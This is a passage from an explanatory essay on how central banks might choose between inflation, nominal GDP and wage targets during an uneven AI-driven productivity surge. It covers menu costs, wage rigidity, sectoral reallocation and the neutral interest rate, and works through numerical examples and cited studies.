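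Some of what a firm loses by changing its price is no loss to the economy. If customers go to a competitor after a price rise, the competitor gains what the firm loses. Caratelli and Halperin note that if all menu costs were of this kind, the best policy would be constant hyperinflation, because every firm would keep its price up to date at no cost to society. They consider this case unlikely and argue that their result holds as long as some of the cost is a loss to the economy.

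### How much the choice of target is worth

Caratelli and Halperin estimate the gain from steady wages by simulating a fuller model of the American economy. It has six sectors, and productivity shocks hit both individual firms and whole sectors. Firms can occasionally change a price for free, as under Calvo pricing. The model roughly matches American data in which about 10 percent of firms change their price in a given month, the median change is about 8 percent and firms spend about 1 percent of revenue on changing prices. The sectoral shocks reproduce most of the variation in American industrial production from 1984 to 2019.

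In this model, switching from inflation targeting to nominal wage targeting is worth 0.32 percent of consumption, or about $190 a year for a household that spends $60,000 a year. The gain comes partly from fewer price changes. It is worthwhile, but an economy growing by 5 percent a year adds as much to consumption in about three weeks.

The estimate could be too high for ordinary times. It compares strict versions of both targets, and a central bank that targeted inflation flexibly, without reacting to some sectoral shocks, would lose less. It also leaves out shocks that hit all sectors alike, which account for nearly a third of the variation in industrial production according to the research Caratelli and Halperin use. When those shocks are to productivity, steady inflation is the better policy.

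The simulated shocks are small, and half of a typical one fades within about 18 months, whereas AI could raise productivity in some sectors by much more, and permanently. A larger productivity gap between sectors would make the choice of target more important, but gains spread across most of the economy would weaken the case for steady wages. The 0.32 percent figure is therefore evidence that uneven productivity matters for monetary policy, but not a forecast of the benefit of an NGDP target during an AI boom.

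### An uneven AI surge

In the worked example, AI raised real growth to 5 percent a year and growth in output per hour from 1.5 to 4.5 percent. If all the acceleration comes from sectors that receive a fifth of total spending, output per hour there has to grow by 16.5 percent a year, while it keeps growing by 1.5 percent everywhere else. The table adds and subtracts growth rates, so wages under the inflation target differ slightly from the earlier figure.

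| Regime | Hourly money wages, % a year | Prices in AI sectors, % a year | Other prices, % a year | Inflation, % a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the surge | 3.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| NGDP path rising 4% a year | 3.5 | −13 | 2 | −1 |
| Inflation target of 2% or price-level path | 6.5 | −10 | 5 | 2 |

On the NGDP path, firms outside the AI sectors keep raising their prices by 2 percent a year, while under the inflation target they have to raise them by 5 percent. A hairdresser who updates the price list whenever it is 5 percent out of date would do so every two and a half years on the NGDP path and every year under the inflation target.

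This comparison assumes that labour is a firm's only cost. In practice firms also buy goods and services from one another, and a hospital that buys cheaper software has lower costs even if it doesn't use AI itself. If wages stayed on their old path, its prices would then rise by less than 2 percent. Caratelli and Halperin extend their model to include purchased inputs and find that the bank should stabilise a mixture of wages and prices:

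W^β × P^(1−β)

In the example, the unaffected firms' price increases stay at 2 percent if inflation is 2 − 3β, where β is labour's weight in costs. If labour is the only cost, β is 1 and inflation should be −1 percent, as on the fixed NGDP path. If purchased inputs make up half of costs, inflation should be 0.5 percent and wages should grow by 5 percent. Karadi and colleagues give labour a weight of only one fifth in their menu-cost model, which implies inflation of 1.4 percent, closer to a 2 percent inflation target than to the fixed NGDP path. Menu costs therefore support lower inflation during an uneven surge, but they don't by themselves justify a 4 percent path for spending.

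The result also depends on how widely AI raises productivity. If every firm gained equally, no relative price would need to change. Karadi and colleagues find that strict price stability is then the best response under menu costs, whether the shock is small or large. Caratelli and Halperin reach a different conclusion about inflation because they study a different shock.

AI's effects will probably fall between these cases, with modest gains in most sectors and very large ones in a few. In the version of the model without purchased inputs, wages should then rise by roughly the average productivity gain among the firms that leave their prices unchanged. If AI made nurses and hairdressers 3 percent more productive and programmers ten times more productive, wages should rise by about 3 percent. Keeping wages flat would force most firms to cut their prices. To follow the rule exactly, a central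 bank would need to know which firms would change their prices and how productive the others had become.

If AI affects more than half of the economy, the argument can reverse. Suppose that 60 of the town's 100 firms double their output per hour. The bank could let wages double too, so that these 60 firms keep their old prices and only the other 40 change theirs. The policy with the lowest menu costs would then raise the price level by about a third. Caratelli and Halperin call this case perverse, and it requires all 60 firms to have the same gain, which is unlikely with AI. But it shows that the policy requiring the fewest costly price changes doesn't always let prices fall.

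### When wages are sticky too

So far wages have adjusted freely. In 2000 the economists Christopher Erceg, Dale Henderson and Andrew Levin studied an economy in which both prices and wages are sticky in the Calvo manner. The loss that a central bank should minimise then has three parts:

loss = a × (output gap)² + b × (price inflation)² + c × (wage inflation)²

The weight b is larger when prices are stickier, and c is larger when wages are stickier. Wage inflation does harm for the same reason as price inflation. When some wages adjust and others don't, employers hire too many of the workers whose pay is out of date and too few of the rest.

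A productivity surge raises the real wage, so the bank cannot keep both prices and money wages steady. In the worked example, real wages have to grow 3 percentage points a year faster than before. Suppose firms and workers are used to 2 percent inflation and 3.5 percent raises, and only departures from these rates do harm. If b and c are equal and the output gap stays closed, the bank should lower inflation and increase raises by 1.5 points each, to 0.5 percent and 5 percent. If c is twice as large as b, inflation should be zero and raises should be 4.5 percent. Only if prices are fully flexible should the bank keep raises at 3.5 percent and let prices fall by 1 percent a year.

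Caratelli and Halperin get a similar result with a fixed cost of changing wages, such as the cost of renegotiating a union contract. They find that when prices are flexible and wages are costly to change, the central bank should keep wages steady after a productivity gain in one sector. They cite Guerreiro and colleagues (2024), whose survey estimate of this cost is 1.75 percent of wages. The harm caused when wages cannot fall is a separate problem, because it depends on which workers need a pay cut.

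Garín, Lester and Sims tested simple rules in a New Keynesian model with sticky prices and wages (*On the Desirability of Nominal GDP Targeting*, 2016). They measured how much worse off people were under each rule than in an economy where prices and wages adjust freely. Stabilising the output gap worked best, and NGDP targeting did nearly as well. In the paper's 2015 version, NGDP targeting also did better than a Taylor rule and much better than inflation targeting. Its advantage over both was largest after supply shocks and when wages were sticky relative to prices.

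In one respect, this is stronger evidence for an NGDP target than the menu-cost model is, because it doesn't require productivity gains to be uneven. An AI surge might also strengthen the case for NGDP targeting. Garín and colleagues find that it may outperform output-gap targeting when the central bank observes the gap with error. But their comparison depends on how sticky wages are relative to prices. If wages adjusted quickly and prices slowly, inflation targeting would cause smaller welfare losses.

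### Sectors with flexible prices

Even under Calvo pricing, the best policy may let AI lower the overall price level. In 2001, Kosuke Aoki studied an economy with one flexible-price sector and one sticky-price sector. Changes in flexible prices do no harm because every firm in that sector can adjust its price at the same time, so the central bank should ignore them and stabilise prices in the sticky sector. Halperin uses this result to explain why central banks should not respond to swings in energy prices, which change frequently.

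If AI services had equally flexible prices, the same argument would apply to them. In the example where the AI sector receives a fifth of spending, the bank would keep inflation at 2 percent for the other four fifths. Wages would grow by 3.5 percent and overall inflation would be −1 percent, the same as on the fixed NGDP path. The bank could do this under inflation targeting by choosing a price index that leaves out AI services, but it would have to explain to the public why the index excluded the services that were getting cheaper.

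The usual advice is to stabilise the prices that are hardest to change. *Nominal rigidities, rational inattention, and the optimal monetary policy* (2026) challenges this advice with a model in which firms choose how closely to follow the economy. Firms with flexible prices follow it less closely, presumably because they can correct a mistake quickly. When information is hard enough to acquire, the best policy gives less weight to the sectors with stickier prices. A central bank that ignored flexible AI prices could then make it harder for AI firms to set them well.

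### When firms know only their own costs

George-Marios Angeletos and Jennifer La'O (2020) studied firms with incomplete information about the economy. In their model too, the price level should fall when output rises, which reduces mistakes about what is happening to money and spending.

In the 100-firm town, for example, if the bank keeps wages steady, the AI firm can set the right price by looking at its own costs, and the other 99 don't need to know that anything has happened. If the bank keeps the price level steady, all 100 firms have to work out how much wages and spending will rise, which depends on the AI firm's productivity gain. Some will guess too high and others too low.

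AI could make this problem worse, because firms may know how well a new system works in their own offices long before anyone knows its effect on the whole economy. The central bank faces the same information problem. Both need less information under a fixed path for spending, but firms must still estimate their costs if AI also changes the prices of what they buy.

### If AI makes prices easier to change

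AI may weaken the argument about menu costs by making them smaller. Lenzu expects automated pricing and real-time demand forecasts to reduce the cost of working out a new price, so firms may change prices more often. In the Phillips curve for Calvo pricing, if the share of firms unable to change their price in a given quarter fell from 75 to 50 percent, the response of inflation to changes in firms' costs would rise from about 0.09 to 0.5.

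Lenzu also describes opposing forces. Pricing software can track competitors more closely, which may make each firm less willing to change its price when only its own costs change. Large firms adopt AI more readily than small ones, so AI may also increase their market power. Prices could then change more often without following costs more closely.

Cheaper price changes would reduce the damage from choosing the wrong target. In the basic menu-cost model, the loss from inflation targeting is proportional to the menu cost, so halving that cost would halve the loss if the same firms change their prices. Electronic shelf labels could remove most of the labour that Levy's team timed, but they would not make customers dislike price changes any less. If customers mind price rises more than price cuts, the case for an inflation target would be weaker during an uneven AI surge, because that target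 requires unaffected firms to raise prices faster.

### What data could settle the question

The most useful evidence would show how the cost of a price change depends on its size. If a 20 percent change costs a firm about as much as a 2 percent change, a few large changes are better than many small ones. If the larger change costs a hundred times as much, as in Rotemberg's model, the central bank should spread the changes across sectors. Caratelli and Halperin know of no study that has measured this relationship. A researcher could start with firms' records of staff time, lost sales and customer complaints after price changes of different sizes.

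AI could provide a test of menu-cost models against Calvo pricing. Suppose a new system halves the cost of translation but does not change the cost of haircuts. With menu costs, nearly all translation agencies should soon cut their prices, because their old prices would be far too high. Under Calvo pricing, only some agencies should cut their prices at first, and the size of the saving should not affect how quickly the rest follow. Researchers would need data on many agencies' costs and their prices for the same service. Average prices alone would not show whether every agency had made a small cut or a few had made large ones.

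Lenzu also calls for detailed price data and figures on input costs by sector. Without both, economists can't tell whether inflation responds faster because firms have changed how they set prices or because spending has shifted towards industries where prices were always flexible. Productivity figures by sector would show whether AI's gains were concentrated enough for the menu-cost argument to apply.

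The size of individual price changes may be a poor measure of how much inflation distorts relative prices. Economists have found that higher inflation does not make these changes much larger, and many have concluded that it does little to distort relative prices. *The Cost of Inflation* (Veetil 2026) shows that this need not follow when firms buy from one another. In the model, inflation can be almost unrelated to the size of price changes and still distort relative prices considerably, depending on who supplies whom. A study of an AI surge would therefore have to follow prices along supply chains, from AI companies to the firms that use their services and on to those firms' customers.

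## Wage rigidity, labour's share and unemployment in disrupted sectors

Employers raise pay readily but seldom cut it, a pattern economists call downward nominal wage rigidity. The sticky-wage models discussed so far leave this out because they treat raises and pay cuts as equally difficult. In an AI surge, employers who can't cut pay in declining occupations may cut jobs instead.

In the worked example, average hourly pay on the 4 percent NGDP path kept growing by 3.5 percent a year, as before the surge. An employer could therefore lower an occupation's pay by more than 3 percent a year relative to the average by freezing it. AI may require larger changes in relative pay, and employers have less room to make them without cutting wages if AI also reduces workers' share of income.

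### If the labour share falls from 60 to 54 percent

Suppose the labour share falls from 60 to 54 percent over the five years of the surge, which means that it shrinks by a factor of about 0.979 each year. Average hourly money wages then grow as follows:

NGDP path: 1.04 × 0.979 ÷ 1.005 ≈ 1.013, or 1.3 percent a year

inflation target: 1.071 × 0.979 ÷ 1.005 ≈ 1.043, or 4.3 percent a year

Real hourly wages grow by 2.3 percent a year instead of 4.5 percent in both cases, but the choice of target affects how many workers' nominal wages have to fall.

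The table shows how much nominal pay has to change for an occupation, say paralegals, whose market pay falls by 20 percent relative to the average over the five years. The last column shows how long a pay freeze takes to lower any occupation's relative pay by 10 percent.

| Target and labour share | Average hourly money wages, % a year | Paralegals' money pay after five years | Years of frozen pay for a 10% relative cut |
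|---|---|---|---|
| NGDP path, share stays at 60% | 3.5 | −5% | 3.1 |
| NGDP path, share falls to 54% | 1.3 | −15% | 8.0 |
| Inflation target, share stays at 60% | 6.6 | +10% | 1.7 |
| Inflation target, share falls to 54% | 4.3 | −1% | 2.5 |

Even when the labour share falls, paralegals hardly need a pay cut under an inflation target, or under a price-level target that the central bank hits every year, but they need a large one on the NGDP path.

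Average money wages would fall on the NGDP path only if the labour share dropped below about 51 percent within five years, which would be an extraordinary shift. More likely, the average would rise slowly while many occupations needed pay cuts.

### How often employers cut pay

Surveys are a poor guide to pay cuts because researchers often calculate hourly wages by dividing reported earnings by reported hours, and a mistake in either can look like a cut. *Aggregate Nominal Wage Adjustments* (Grigsby, Hurst and Yildirmaz, 2019) avoids this problem by using records from ADP, a company that ran the payroll for about an eighth of American workers between 2008 and 2016. The records show each worker's base pay, meaning the contractual hourly wage or salary, separately from bonuses.

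Only 2.4 percent of workers who stayed with the same employer took a cut in base pay in a given year, and about a third had no change. Among those who stayed for two years, base pay rose by an average of 3.7 percent a year. Pay freezes were common even though the average raise was about as large as it would be on the NGDP path with a steady labour share. The comparison is loose because raises for people who stay in a job partly reward experience, but average pay growth of 1.3 percent would surely mean more freezes.

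Employers cut pay more often under pressure. In 2009 and 2010, after the financial crisis, 4.2 percent of workers who kept their jobs took a base-pay cut, compared with 2 percent in 2012–16. Cuts were most common in the hardest-hit industries, such as construction and manufacturing, and at shrinking firms. Even then, ten times as many workers had their pay frozen as cut.

Bonuses make pay more flexible for some workers. With bonuses included, 15.7 percent of workers who stayed in their jobs earned less than the year before, as did 23.6 percent of those in the best-paid quarter of the workforce. This flexibility could soften an AI shock to well-paid office work. But a firm can cancel a bonus only once, and workers in the lower-paid half receive little or no bonus pay.

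Pay can also fall when people change jobs. Grigsby and colleagues found that 38 percent of people who moved to a new employer accepted lower base pay. Fewer people change jobs in a recession, so this source of flexibility shrinks when it would be most useful. The study also found that new hires' pay moves almost in step with that of similar workers already at the firm, so firms cannot easily offer newcomers much less than existing staff.

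### How inflation eases changes in relative pay

In 1972 James Tobin argued that inflation "greases the wheels" of the labour market. At any time some occupations are gaining value and others are losing it. If prices and average pay rise by several percent a year, an employer can lower a worker's real wage by holding the money wage constant. With no inflation, the same reduction may require a pay cut that workers would resent, so the employer lays people off instead. Consistent with this account, *Downward nominal wage rigidity and the optimal inflation target* (Aktug, 2025) reports a correlation of −0.65 between inflation and the share of American workers with unchanged pay from 1980 to 2020.

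Inflation also makes it harder to set pay correctly, an effect Groshen and Schweitzer (1999) call "sand" in *Inflation and Unemployment Revisited*. Employers who are unsure how fast prices will rise may give different raises for the same work, which changes relative wages for no good reason.

Aktug estimates the best inflation rate, given that inflation lets real wages fall without cuts in money wages but also leaves some prices outdated. The model combines Calvo pricing with workers whose individual productivity rises and falls. Their money wages can rise freely, but a wage that ought to fall has only some chance of being cut each quarter. In the version matched to base pay, in which a third of workers have frozen wages in a given year, that chance is 5 percent and the best inflation rate is 8.8 percent. Raising inflation from 2 percent to that rate would be worth about 3.5 percent of consumption.

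The estimate depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Version of the model | Best inflation rate, % |
|---|---|
| Matched to base pay (33.2% of wages frozen each year) | 8.8 |
| Matched to total pay (11.6% frozen) | 6.8 |
| Base pay, prices last nine months instead of seven | 6.0 |
| Total pay, prices last nine months | 4.8 |
| Total pay, workers' productivity varies half as much | 4.4 |
| Total pay, prices last 11 months | 3.6 |
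| Fixed cost of a wage cut, with parameters from an earlier study | 3.2 |

Earlier research reviewed by Aktug mostly found lower figures, about 1 to 5 percent. The economist Michael Elsby found in 2009 that employers who know they can't cut pay later may hold back raises in good years, which leaves them with less need to cut pay in bad ones. This is one reason to doubt the high estimates. The model also omits several harmful effects of high inflation, including greater economic volatility and disagreement about future inflation. The model is a reason to worry about very low wage growth, but 8.8 percent is not a credible target for a real central bank.

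Productivity growth also reduces the need for money wage cuts, because it raises average money wages at any given inflation rate. The model assumes productivity growth of 1.6 percent a year, so 2 percent inflation goes with wage growth of about 3.6 percent. On the NGDP path with a steady labour share, wages grow at nearly the same rate even though prices fall by 1 percent a year. Falling prices would therefore not make wage rigidity worse than it is under today's 2 percent target. If the labour share falls to 54 percent, wages grow by 1.3 percent a year. In the model, that wage growth corresponds to slight deflation, at which wage rigidity costs at least 5 percent of consumption.

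An inflation target does better on this count whatever happens to the labour share, because it adds about three points to wage growth. In Aktug's model, an extra point of inflation reduces the loss from wage rigidity by roughly 0.3 percent of consumption in the total-pay version and nearly 0.8 percent in the base-pay version. Three points would be worth between 0.9 and 2.4 percent, less the loss from more outdated prices. Caratelli and Halperin estimate the gain from steady wages under menu costs at only 0.32 percent. The two models differ too much for an exact comparison, but downward rigidity could easily outweigh the savings on price changes.

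### When demand moves from one sector to another

Wage rigidity can also make above-target inflation the best policy after a one-time shift between sectors. *Monetary Policy in Times of Structural Reallocation* (Guerrieri, Lorenzoni and colleagues, 2021) shows this in a model where consumers permanently move some of their spending from sector A to sector B. Workers can't change sectors at first. Money wages can rise but not fall, and changing prices is costly. The central bank controls total spending.

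In their main example, sector B's share of spending goes from 50 to 52 percent. The results below follow from the model's equations.

| Total spending | Unemployment in sector A | Price rise in sector B | Average inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8% below its old level | 7.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Unchanged | 4.0% | 4.0% | about 2% |
| 4.2% above its old level | 0% | 8.3% | about 4% |

Sector A's products should become cheaper relative to sector B's, but wages in sector A can't fall, so its prices can't either. If the central bank wants no inflation, it has to reduce spending until sector B has no shortage of workers, which raises unemployment in sector A. If the bank instead lets prices rise in sector B, customers switch back to sector A and its workers keep their jobs.

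The central bank should therefore accept some inflation above the model's target of zero, because the first small price rises do almost no harm, while every job saved is a clear gain. With the cost of price changes assumed in the example, the best level of spending is roughly 2 percent above the old one, which leaves a little unemployment in sector A and inflation of about 3 percent. If price changes were cheap enough, the bank should raise spending until it reaches full employment. Pricing software could strengthen the case for tolerating inflation after such a shift by making prices cheaper to change.

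A strict inflation target does worst in this example, and a steady level of spending does better. The ranking was reversed in the productivity surge, because an inflation target made spending grow faster. An AI boom would combine both kinds of change, so the result supports flexibility about inflation more than it supports a nominal GDP path. The example also starts with no wage growth, so any fall in relative pay requires a pay cut. If average pay were already rising by 3.5 percent a year, employers could make part of the adjustment with pay freezes, and the economy would need less extra inflation.

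A better price index wouldn't solve the problem. The standard advice to stabilise prices in the stickiest sector fails here because the sticky sector is whichever one is losing demand, and the central bank can't predict which that will be. Cantelmo and Melina (2020), in *Sectoral Labor Mobility and Optimal Monetary Policy*, add that the best index depends on how easily workers change sectors. When moving is hard, wages have to adjust more, and the central bank should give more weight to inflation in sectors it would otherwise play down, such as small ones or those with flexible prices. That weakens the argument for leaving AI services out of the target index, since few displaced office workers can quickly become AI engineers.

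### Whether easy money helps people move

Some economists worry that easy monetary policy keeps failing businesses open and so delays the move to growing ones. Guerrieri and colleagues tested this in a model where workers can move from sector A to sector B at a cost.

In one version of the model, money wages are fixed. Sector B can't attract workers with better pay, so they leave sector A only when they have trouble finding work there. Easier monetary policy creates jobs in sector A, which slows the move to sector B, so the central bank should tolerate more unemployment than it otherwise would.

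In the other version, wages can rise. Extra spending pushes up pay in sector B, where workers are scarce. It also creates jobs in sector A, which encourages people to stay there, but the higher pay in sector B has a stronger effect. The central bank should therefore be more expansionary than if nobody could move. In both versions, too few people move on their own because they ignore the benefits to others. Someone who leaves sector A makes it easier for those who stay to find work and relieves the shortage in sector B.

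The evidence on pay favours the second version. About two thirds of the workers in the ADP records who stayed with their employer got a raise in a typical year. Guerrieri and colleagues also cite research by Jonathon Hazell and Bledi Taska, who found that advertised wages go up in American states where unemployment falls but don't go down where it rises. But nobody has yet directly measured which effect is stronger. Displaced workers may also lack the skills for better-paid jobs, in which case higher pay there would attract few of them.

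In the paper's example, a subsidy for moving allowed the central bank to eliminate unemployment with much lower inflation than under monetary policy alone. Training grants or relocation help could serve the same purpose in an AI transition under any of the three targets.

### Unemployment that more spending can and can't cure

Suppose a paralegal earns $30 an hour, but AI has reduced the value of the work to $27. If the employer can't cut pay, the job is at risk. Faster growth in total spending raises what employers will pay for all kinds of work, so the paralegal's work will soon be worth $30 again. Monetary policy can prevent this kind of unemployment, though it causes some inflation.

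If an AI system can do a $30-an-hour paralegal's work for $2 an hour, no reasonable amount of extra spending will save the job, because average pay would have to rise fifteenfold before $30 was competitive. The paralegal needs a different occupation, and extra spending can help only by making sure other employers are hiring.

Cook (2026), in *Opening Remarks for the “AI and Productivity across the Economy” Panel*, was concerned with the second kind. She suggested that AI may displace workers before it creates new jobs for them, so unemployment could rise while output grows strongly. She therefore warned that higher unemployment may not mean slack. She thought education and workforce policies might be better suited to the problem because they can target the people affected.

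Guerrieri and colleagues describe a similar choice between unemployment and inflation, but in their model the central bank can partly reduce unemployment in a declining sector, and its best response is to accept some extra inflation. Cook's argument therefore doesn't by itself justify holding inflation at 2 percent while unemployment rises.

The strongest evidence against her view comes from a 2020 study by Gabriel Chodorow-Reich and Johannes Wieland. They found that large movements of workers between industries raise unemployment in recessions but seem to have no effect on it in expansions. If AI follows this pattern, a marked rise in unemployment would be a sign that demand is too weak to create jobs for the workers changing industries. But AI could differ from earlier shifts if it reduces the need for workers in many industries at once, leaving them fewer places to go.

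Barr (2026), also a Fed governor, takes a position between the two in *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* He agrees that monetary policy can't remove structural unemployment, the kind that persists in a healthy economy, but warns that policymakers may be unable at the time to tell it apart from unemployment caused by an ordinary downturn. He also finds the record of past efforts to help displaced workers discouraging, which makes it risky to rely on training programmes alone.

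Under a nominal GDP level target, the central bank would have less need to diagnose the cause of unemployment. It would ease if weak demand had reduced spending below the target path, but not if AI had made workers' skills obsolete while spending stayed on the path. Low inflation is a less reliable signal to ease, since a productivity surge can also cause it. The weakness of a nominal GDP target is that unemployment caused by rigid wages can rise when labour's share of income falls, even if total spending is exactly on target.

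### What AI had done to jobs by early 2026

In February 2026, American unemployment was 4.3 percent and layoffs were low. Barr concluded from the available research that AI had not yet substantially affected total employment or meaningfully affected wages. The clearest losses were among people starting their careers. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in ADP payroll records that employment of young workers in exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, had fallen relative to that of experienced workers in the same occupations and young workers in other occupations. Cook also noted weaker demand for coders and higher unemployment among recent graduates.

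AI had mostly changed the work people did within firms. Research that Barr cites found that workers spent more time on tasks AI couldn't do, and that firms expanded employment in other areas. In a New York Fed survey, far more firms using AI planned to retrain staff than to lay them off.

This pattern is consistent with rigid wages, because a firm that won't cut existing staff's pay, and sets newcomers' pay in line with it, can still save money by hiring fewer beginners. The pattern is equally consistent with AI doing the tasks that beginners used to do. Pay data for entry-level jobs could help distinguish the two explanations. Faster growth in spending might help if pay stayed level while applicants queued for fewer openings, but not if employers didn't want beginners even at much lower pay.

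### Targeting wages or labour income

A central bank could avoid the slow wage growth on the NGDP path by switching to nominal wage targeting. To keep average hourly pay growing by 3.5 percent a year while the labour share fell to 54 percent, it would have to let spending grow by 6.2 percent a year instead of 4, and inflation would be 1.2 percent. Paralegals in the earlier example would need a pay cut of 5 percent over five years instead of 15 percent.

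*Inherited Wage Dispersion and Optimal Discretion in a Dual-Rigidity TANK Model* (Miyazaki, 2026) provides some support for watching wages. The model has sticky prices, sticky wages and two kinds of household, one of which can't save. The best policy clearly outperforms a rule that responds only to price inflation, mostly because it keeps wage growth steadier after changes in technology. But the model makes pay cuts no harder than raises, so the result supports steady wage growth without showing how fast wages should grow. Rules that also respond to other economy-wide measures come close to the best policy or beat it, so a central bank may not need to make wages its only target.

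Downward wage rigidity makes average pay a poor indicator of a slump. When demand falls, employers freeze pay and lay off workers, so wage growth may slow only a little while unemployment rises sharply. If the lowest-paid workers lose their jobs first, average pay can even rise. A central bank that looked only at wages might then tighten policy when it should ease.

Total labour income, which is average hourly pay multiplied by hours worked, avoids this problem because it falls when people lose their jobs. A target path for labour income that rises by 4 percent a year matches the wage target if hours grow by 0.5 percent a year. If hours instead fell by 1 percent a year, the labour-income target would let hourly pay grow by about 5 percent, making it easier to lower relative pay in declining occupations.

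A central bank that targeted labour income would risk treating every fall in labour's share as a shortage of spending. If AI cut the share from 60 to 40 percent in five years while real output grew by 5 percent a year, keeping labour income on its path would require spending to grow by nearly 13 percent a year and prices by more than 7 percent. Workers would still receive only 40 percent of national income. The bank could reduce the damage by following the labour-income path only while inflation stayed at or below 2 percent. At the same rate of real growth, this cap would bind if the labour share was on course to fall below about 52 percent within five years.

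## Expected growth, interest rates and inflation during the AI build-out

In most of the examples so far, a surge began with extra output, but in 2026 American spending on AI ran ahead of the output it should eventually bring. ABC News' *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh warns of AI 'shock' for economy* (2026) reports that Warsh told a Bangkok conference in October that AI investment was a shock hitting demand before supply. An AI boom can therefore raise inflation first and lower it later. How a central bank should set interest rates in the meantime depends largely on how much future growth people already expect, because their expectations move r*.

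### How expected growth raises r*

In the simplest models, r* has two parts:

r* = time preference + (aversion to uneven consumption × expected growth)

Time preference is the extra return people want just for waiting. Aversion to uneven consumption, the σ in the New Keynesian spending equation, measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. Growth here means growth in consumption per person.

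Suppose a household spends $50,000 this year and expects to spend $51,250 next year, 2.5 percent more. With an aversion of 1, it values an extra dollar next year about 2.5 percent less than an extra dollar now, because it will have more by then. If it also wants 1 percent for waiting, it will save only if the real interest rate is at least 3.5 percent. At a lower rate, it would rather borrow and spend some of next year's income now. Households can't all do that, because next year's goods haven't been produced yet, so the rate has to rise until they are willing to wait.

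The table shows r* in percent, assuming a time preference of 1 percent. The second row adds one point of growth, and the third adds three points, as in the worked example.

| Expected growth per person, % a year | Aversion of 0.5 | Aversion of 1 | Aversion of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.75 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| 2.5 | 2.25 | 3.5 | 6.0 |
| 4.5 | 3.25 | 5.5 | 10.0 |

The formula is a better guide to changes in r* than to its level. With 1.5 percent growth and an aversion of 1, it gives an r* more than twice the 1.1 percent implied by Fed policymakers' median estimate in March 2026. One likely reason for the gap is that the formula leaves out what people save as insurance against bad luck. Economists also disagree about the right value for the aversion, so an extra point of growth might raise r* by half a point or by two points.

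Only future growth affects r*, as St. Louis Fed president Musalem points out in a note to his May speech. If AI has raised productivity by 1 percent and people expect a tenth of that gain to fade next year, they expect growth to be 0.1 points lower than usual, and r* falls slightly. If productivity growth has instead risen by one point and people expect half of that increase to last into next year, r* rises by half a point with an aversion of 1. The same good productivity figure can therefore justify a lower or a higher interest rate. Barr raises the possibility that AI will only offset the fading effects of earlier technologies, keeping productivity growth near its historical trend. In that case r* would hardly change.

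### Building before the capacity exists

r* also rises when firms want to borrow more to invest. Barr cites an estimate that AI investment will require $1 trillion of new debt over five years, or about $200 billion a year. In 2025 he modestly raised his own estimate of r* because of higher productivity.

In an economy that can produce $100 of goods, households buy $80 and firms invest $20. If AI companies then order another $1 of data centres, and households spend 1 percent more, or 80 cents, because their shares have gone up, orders come to $101.80. The data centres add nothing to output until they are running and customers have learned to use them. Imports can fill part of the gap, since many chips come from abroad. Firms will respond to the remaining excess demand by paying overtime and raising prices, unless the central bank raises interest rates enough to make people postpone some spending.

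If the data centres later raise capacity by 3 percent, the economy can produce $103 of output, more than the original $101.80 of orders. Inflation then tends to fall unless spending grows again. The gain in capacity could take a long time, because firms also have to put staff time into software, training and new procedures before AI makes them more productive. Musalem notes that this can make measured productivity dip before it rises.

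Barr warns that AI investment could raise inflation in the short term if data centres need more power than the electricity grid can supply. Higher electricity prices would raise costs for nearly every firm, including those that don't use AI. Jefferson said in February that AI-related demand could raise inflation temporarily unless monetary policy offset it, even if AI eventually greatly expanded the economy's capacity.

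### One extra point of growth, expected or not

The Chicago Fed's *The AI Revolution and Monetary Policy* (2026) simulates ten years in which productivity grows one percentage point a year faster than usual. It expands on a May speech by the bank's president, Austan Goolsbee. Its New Keynesian model has sticky prices and wages but no capital, so it leaves out data-centre construction. The paper finds that adding capital doesn't change the results qualitatively. In the model, the central bank follows a Taylor rule in which r* moves with the economy.

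| What people expect | How the bank treats r* | Inflation | Output gap | Policy rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every gain is a surprise | r* doesn't change | Falls | Positive | About 75 basis points lower |
| Everyone foresees all ten years | Follows r* up | Falls about as much | About the same | About 50 basis points higher |
| Everyone foresees all ten years | Ignores the rise in r* | Rises, then dips below normal after about five years | Much larger | Rises by more than in the second case |

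When every productivity gain is a surprise, people keep expecting growth to return to normal, so they have no reason to spend more in anticipation of higher incomes. Wages lag behind productivity, which lowers firms' costs and leads them to raise output above potential. Under the Taylor rule, the effect of low inflation outweighs that of the output gap, so the central bank cuts its interest rate.

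When everyone foresees the gains, firms hold prices down from the start, because today's prices may still apply when their costs fall. Inflation and the output gap therefore behave much as before, so the 125-basis-point difference between the two policy rates must come almost entirely from r*. This corresponds to an aversion of about 1.25 in the formula.

In the third case, the central bank ignores r*. In the New Keynesian spending equation, today's output gap depends on how far and for how long people expect the real rate to stay below r*. With an aversion of 1, expecting it to stay one percentage point below r* for ten years would immediately push output 10 percent above potential. The simulated bank reacts before output rises that far, but inflation and the interest rate still end up higher than if it had followed r* from the beginning.

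In actual booms, people expect some of the extra growth and are surprised by the rest. Models like this one are close to linear, so the result should be a weighted average of the first two cases. If people expected 60 percent of the extra growth, the two effects would cancel and the policy rate would not change.

The Chicago Fed economists estimate that American output per hour has grown about 2.5 percent a year since 2023, compared with 1.1 percent in 2011–19. Scaling up the simulations to match this 1.4-point increase for ten years would give a policy rate about 105 basis points lower if the gains were a surprise and about 70 basis points higher if everyone foresaw them.

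### Waller's objections

Fed governor Christopher Waller, on the same panel as Goolsbee, thought expected growth had a fairly small effect on spending in practice. People used to one standard of living may raise it only gradually, even if they know they will be richer. The Chicago Fed economists therefore added habits with a strength of 0.7, meaning roughly that people judge this quarter's consumption by how far it exceeds 70 percent of last quarter's. Consumption then responded more smoothly, but the main results held.

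Waller also pointed to households that live from one pay cheque to the next and can't borrow against future raises. The results held when about a third of households were in this position, a share the economists consider realistic, and when they combined such households with habits. They held even at 99 percent, because the remaining 1 percent could still choose between saving and spending, and their choices determined r*.

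This answer to Waller is weaker than it first appears, because he questioned the size of the effect. In the simulation with full foresight, the policy rate rises only because r* rises by more than the 75 basis points that the other terms in the Taylor rule subtract. If r* rose by half as much, the bank would lower its rate by about 12 basis points instead of raising it by 50. A sizeable response of r* to expected growth is therefore necessary to the case for higher rates, but not to the case for following r* up or down.

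### Long-term interest rates as evidence of expected growth

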